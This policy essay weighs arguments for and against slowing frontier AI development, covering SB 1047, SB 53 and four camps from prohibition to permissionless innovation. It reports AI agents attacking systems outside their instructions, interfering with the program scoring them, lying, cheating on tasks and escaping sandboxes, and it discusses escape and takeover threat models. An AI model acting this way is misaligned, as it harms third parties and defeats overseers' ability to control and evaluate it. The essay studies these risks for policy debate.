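For years, AI researchers who saw no point in preparing for dangerous AI could compare it to overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reported that in early 2015 a journalist asked Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, about warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng replied that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overcrowded in a few hundred years, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he repeated a shorter version a year later.

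Ng claimed that the danger was very far away and that nobody knew how to work on it. His evidence for the first claim was that machine translation programs had been trained on far more translated text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. He therefore thought human-level AI would need very different methods. The second claim matters more for policy, because early work on even a near danger is wasted if nobody knows what to do.

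In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. Russell also disagreed with Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Companies are already spending huge sums to build more capable AI, so he thought the situation was more like moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe on arrival.

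Russell's reply answers Ng's first claim well. It answers the second less well, because people know what an asteroid is and roughly how to deflect one, whereas in 2015 Ng could reasonably say that he had nothing to work on. Safety researchers can now study systems that cheat on tests and break out of sandboxes, so Ng's second claim is largely out of date.

### California's two bills

The charge of absurdity came up again when California tried to legislate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described SB 1047 as a bill against catastrophic harm from AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing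 it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks.

The technology industry association Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that SB 1047 would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Its policy director later said in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told the broadcaster KQED, "It's not science fiction at all." He said that people were already trying to do things like shut down the electric grid, and that AI might make it easier.

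Each man had a different part of the bill in mind. Wiener was talking about people who misuse AI, but the bill's list of critical harms also included a model acting on its own to do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. In 2024, that was the part that sounded far-fetched.

Chamber of Progress had a better objection, that developers would have to vouch for a model's safety before training it, when nobody could know what it would be able to do. But the fact that such models were "not yet known to exist" was a poor reason to wait. xAI released Grok 3, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 calculations to train, in February 2025, less than five months after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Grok 3 was not catastrophic, but a legislature that had waited for such a model to exist would have had no time to write a law for it.

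In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on a large model even if the model did only basic tasks.

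Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that legislators had dropped the duties before training, the shutdown requirement and the annual outside audits. Developers now have 15 days, rather than 72 hours, to report a critical safety incident, or one day if people are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty for a first violation is now $1 million. Under SB 1047 it would have been 10% of the model's computing bill, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million.

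In SB 53, the legislators kept the scenario that critics had mocked. The law defines catastrophic risk to include a model that evades its developer's control, as well as one that contributes to 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. In Manson's terms for precautionary principles, the legislators kept the damage condition much the same but weakened the remedy. The law also makes a modest provision for correcting mistakes by requiring a state department to recommend updates every year, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

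Even SB 53 was disputed, with Anthropic supporting it and Chamber of Progress opposing it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. People who disagree about a reporting duty are likely to disagree much more about slowing development. There are roughly four camps on that question.

### Prohibition now

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Developers train an AI system, a network of billions of numbers, until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals line by line. Nobody can tell from these numbers what the system will do in a new situation. If a system far more capable than people turned out to have the wrong goals, people would get no second attempt at setting them. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that in 2022 Yudkowsky called it "obvious"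 that humanity would not solve this problem, known as the alignment problem.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 calculations. That limit is a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, so training another model on that scale would be illegal, though people could keep using existing ones. Inspectors would monitor any group of more than 16 advanced chips (16 of them cost about $500,000 in total in 2025).

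The treaty would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing power would soon fail without it. They cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today would take only 10^24 in about 4.2 years, and developers could train it without breaking the limit.

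As evidence, Scher and colleagues point out that developers have failed at much easier tasks. Companies have tried hard to stop their models from lying to users, cheating on tasks and giving in to cleverly worded requests, but the models still do all three. They also argue that nobody needs to share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. In their view, even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

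A much wider group supports a conditional ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments would lift only after "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The number of signatures shows that worry about superintelligence is widespread, though few signatories can have studied the technical question.

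*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that they make an extraordinary claim and support it with thought experiments. This is largely fair, because no experiment on present models can show what a superintelligence would do. The failures that Scher and colleagues list also have another possible explanation. A company can sell a chatbot that sometimes lies, so it may not have tried as hard to prevent this as it would if lives depended on it. But the review answers the claim that everyone would die. Someone who thinks a 10% chance is enough to justify a ban can accept most of the review, but still has to defend the 10% estimate, which is no easier to test.

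### Deliberate pacing

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a post by the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who uses a car to explain how pacing differs from a pause. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Mowshowitz adds that most of those who signed want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents expect it to, and object only to the far greater speeds that might follow if AI takes over AI research.

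Amodei took up the idea in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

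He also wrote that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People can compare this forecast with events by September 2027, but a year without such attacks would not refute it, because he said only that agents might be able to carry them out.

The case for pacing depends on what people would do with the time. As Gan's model showed, a year's delay is worth a great deal if safety research is productive and nothing if it isn't. Amodei is optimistic. In his November essay, he says the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice".

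Those who want a ban think Amodei is far too optimistic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careful work prevents most problems with today's systems, but doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence. He also criticises Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. To encourage this, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such calls, the other companies often take an interest in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this works, but to have that influence Anthropic has to stay near the front, which gives its rivals a reason to go faster.

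Elon Musk supported the proposal but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public. That would be a much weaker measure, because a model that a company keeps to itself can still escape during a test or help build the next model.

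### Resilience instead of restriction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took some 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and armies to take a long time to trust AI with important decisions, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. On this view, the power people give an AI system matters more than its capabilities.

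Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand whatever goes wrong. A model asked for a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can filter out the fraud whichever model wrote it. They also think that restriction makes societies more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to have powerful models, everyone relies on those companies, and the rest of society could be unprepared for even a single leak.

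Scher and colleagues answer that defenders sometimes lose. It may be much cheaper to make a new pathogen than to protect everyone against it. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers may get capable AI before defenders have fixed their systems.

The incidents of 2026 support each side in part. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test, before any customer had decided how far to trust them. That is a gap in an argument that relies on customers' caution. But resilience was enough for harms of that size, since the victims recovered, the companies repaired the flaws, and nobody died.

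### Freedom to build unless harm is shown

The fourth camp would leave developers free unless someone shows they are doing harm. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, calls this "permissionless innovation". He argues that basing rules on the worst cases prevents the best ones from ever happening, and that courts can apply existing laws on fraud, negligence and defective products. Supporters often cite the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration decided that private companies should take the lead in online commerce, and American companies came to dominate it.

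Other critics of SB 1047 reasoned in the same way. One, writing for AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, objected that the whole bill assumed advanced models *will* be a threat. He also objected that experts did not agree on the safety measures it required, and he thought it would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

The internet is a good precedent for harms that a court can put right afterwards, but a poor one for catastrophes, because no company can pay for them. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets takes a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most what it owns, so its expected liability is only $100 million. Even if the courts worked perfectly, it would have too little reason to be careful. Thierer himself makes an exception for harms that are clear, immediate, irreversible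 and catastrophic. The remaining dispute is whether a danger from AI must be clear and immediate before governments act, which is the question that gave rise to the precautionary principle.

President Trump is close to this camp, and his main argument is competition. His administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after taking office. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he opposed global rules that might control or stifle AI. But he also acknowledged some danger, saying that superintelligence had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He named no measures for managing them.

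Congress has not fully adopted this view either. Leicht recounts in *A Moving Target* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### Whether a slowdown only shifts the lead

Supporters of a ban largely agree with Trump that the United States would gain little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They expect that if both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years.

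Whether a pause by the leader helps depends on its length. Suppose an American company that launches a superintelligence now has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and six months of safety work would lower this to 20%. A less careful rival has a 50% chance. If p is the probability that the rival arrives first because of the pause, the risk after pausing is

(1 − p) × 20% + p × 50% = 20% + 30% × p

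Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a company doesn't pause and 50% if a rival arrives first, and that a long pause would cut the company's own risk to 20%. The long pause lowers the total risk only if the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of arriving first. If the pause uses up the company's entire lead, that chance might be 50%, and the total risk would rise to 35%. But suppose a three-month pause lowers the company's own risk to 25% and gives the rival only a 10% chance of arriving first. The total risk is then 27.5%, which is lower than without a pause. Competition is therefore a reason for one country to avoid long pauses, but not necessarily short ones.

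A rival that has been copying the leader may also slow down when the leader does. If some Chinese progress comes from unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, a slower American frontier leaves less to copy. Amodei wants measures against this practice, and he also wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Keeping chips out would protect the American lead, but it makes an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". At Shenzhen, President Xi did call for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, though the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific mechanism.

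Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no government would race if it understood the danger, because no leader wants to die. They concede that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and a 5% chance of killing everyone. This concession is important because many governments that take the danger seriously are likely to see the odds that way. For states that still refuse a ban, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military force, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. A strike on data centres in China or the United States would risk the nuclear war discussed in earlier sections, so force is a credible threat only against weaker states.

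States within a country also compete. In a 2024 letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might move out of California or withhold their models there, as Meta had done with some of its systems in Europe. This risk is a reason to prefer national laws to state ones, but a weak reason to have no laws at all.

### Whether enforcement would concentrate power

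A strict ban needs an enforcer. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would track chips around the world and interview the researchers able to advance AI, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The agreement would be governed by an executive council, which at first would include only the United States and China. Anyone who distrusts either government has good reason to dislike this arrangement.

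Scher and colleagues reply that power would be even more concentrated without a treaty. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might have an unrivalled economic and military advantage. They add that the American government already inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

The reply is sound for someone who expects superintelligence soon, because either nobody will be able to control it, which would be a disaster, or a handful of people will, which might be another. But someone who thinks superintelligence is remote or impossible sees a new surveillance system and no danger that would justify it. People's views on concentrated power depend heavily on their forecasts, so arguments about liberty alone won't settle their disagreement.

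Milder rules raise the same problem to a lesser degree. Democrats on the House Science Committee feared that SB 1047 would cement the dominance of large AI companies, because small ones could not afford to comply and large ones would influence the regulator. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by applying its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a smaller company, exempt from those requirements, could also build a dangerous model.

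### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Ng thought that job losses were a bigger worry than evil AI. Lofgren made a similar complaint about California's SB 1047, which she called "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (quoted by the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber 2024). If legislators have time for only one AI bill a year, a bill about extinction can displace one about fraud or discrimination.

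There is little sign that concern about catastrophic risk drew attention away from AI's present harms in California. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this effect in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. These experiments are weak evidence about how a legislature or a research funder divides its budget, because money spent on one thing is unavailable for another.

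Many measures also serve both purposes. Requiring companies to report break-ins by their AI agents protects today's victims and gives researchers evidence about how control fails. The objection is strongest against work that would be useful only in the extreme case, such as plans for governing a superintelligence.

### Whether restrictions could be lifted

Restrictions on AI may be hard to undo, even if the fears behind them prove wrong. The history of nuclear power shows how long restrictions can last once people are frightened. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Italy gave up nuclear power, and other European countries later planned to. Russell notes that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate. He rightly argues from this that safety protects the benefits of a technology, since an accident can turn the public against it for decades.

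The proposed conditions for ending a ban would be hard to meet. Those suggested by Scher and colleagues include several years of success in alignment research and wide agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Researchers could build up some of this record on existing models. But the ban would forbid building more capable systems to test the methods on, so sceptics could always say that the results might not carry over. The superintelligence statement also does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. A ban might therefore become permanent even if its supporters meant it to be temporary.

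Leicht has a different worry, that governments will lock in the wrong rules. EU lawmakers first wrote the AI Act to cover particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models, and then had to adjust again when developers began to improve models by letting them compute for longer. He doubts that conditional laws solve the problem. If the condition is vague, companies won't know when the law applies to them. If it is a precise test, a company can avoid the law by training its model to do badly on the test. Legislators also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. He still supports disclosure rules and protection for whistleblowers, which remain useful whatever kind of AI developers build next.

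One partial remedy is an expiry date. If a restriction lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it, those who want to keep it have to make the case for it, and officials don't have to take the blame for lifting it. The restriction could also lapse through neglect just as the danger grows. For a costly restriction, that seems a risk worth taking, since legislators who are still worried can renew it.

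Even so, allowing frontier AI development is harder to reverse than restricting it. A country that finds its restrictions were a mistake can repeal them, though late and against resistance, but nobody can recall published model weights.

### What 2026 changed

By December 2026, new evidence had changed the case for some factual claims in this dispute. In 2015 Ng saw no realistic path from the software of the day to software that turned against people. It would still be wrong to call AI agents "evil", but OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack and tried to interfere with the program that was scoring them. Critics can no longer call it fiction that AI agents act outside their instructions and do damage. OpenAI and Anthropic also both gave up training time, which makes it harder to claim that leading companies would never slow down voluntarily. METR's measurements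 at Anthropic are evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, although the size of the effect is disputed.

The events are much weaker evidence about extinction, because they bear only on whether control can fail, which is one of the steps towards it. Suppose extinction requires first that AI agents escape their controls, and then that such agents become powerful enough to kill everyone and people fail to stop them. In 2025 a sceptic might have put the first step at 20% and the rest, given the first, at 2%, for a total of 0.4%. Now that the first step has happened, her total should be 2%, five times as high. Someone who agreed with her about the rest but had already put the first step at 90% would move only from 1.8% to 2%. This may be why the incidents alarmed some people but barely moved others, including some who were already worried.

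Even the sceptic's increase assumes that the remaining 2% stays the same, but it could rise or fall. The companies tightened their security after the incidents, which should make later failures less likely. But they were slow to discover some of the break-ins, which suggests people might be slow to notice a worse one.

Other claims are about as uncertain as before. Nobody has shown whether alignment methods will work on systems far more capable than people. Nobody knows how productive a year of extra safety research would be. No government has tested whether China and the United States could verify a slowdown, and Trump's refusal means neither country has had to find out.

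### Early action that each camp could accept

The four camps disagree more about slowing development than about measures that impose little burden. The table shows what each camp's reasoning implies, which may differ from what individual members would say.

| Measure | Prohibition | Pacing | Resilience | Freedom to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
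| Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Yes, but far too little | Yes | Yes | Often opposed if compulsory |
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | Yes, but far too little | Yes | As a source of evidence | Only if voluntary |
| Slower development of frontier AI | As a first step | Yes | No | No |
| Halt to frontier development | Yes | Only if AI can't be made safe | No | No |

Human control of nuclear launch gets the widest support because it places no burden on private developers. Thierer's principle protects people who want to build and sell things, and launching nuclear weapons is not a commercial activity. The harm would be irreversible and catastrophic, so the measure might fail only his requirement that the harm be clear and immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to decide how much power AI gets, and a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is a very simple case of that.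 Yudkowsky and Soares have no reason to oppose the measure, but it would do little to address their concern because they think a superintelligence could kill everyone without missiles.

The Trump administration's conduct fits this reading. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules on AI, but during the same visit he and Xi agreed, according to his Treasury Secretary, that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He evidently distinguishes between limits on an industry and limits on what armed forces delegate to machines. The agreement might not survive a more demanding proposal. A rule requiring independent sensors and a minimum time for human review would still cost AI companies nothing, but it would cost the armed forces money and slow them down. They would object mainly for those reasons, whichever camp they belonged to.
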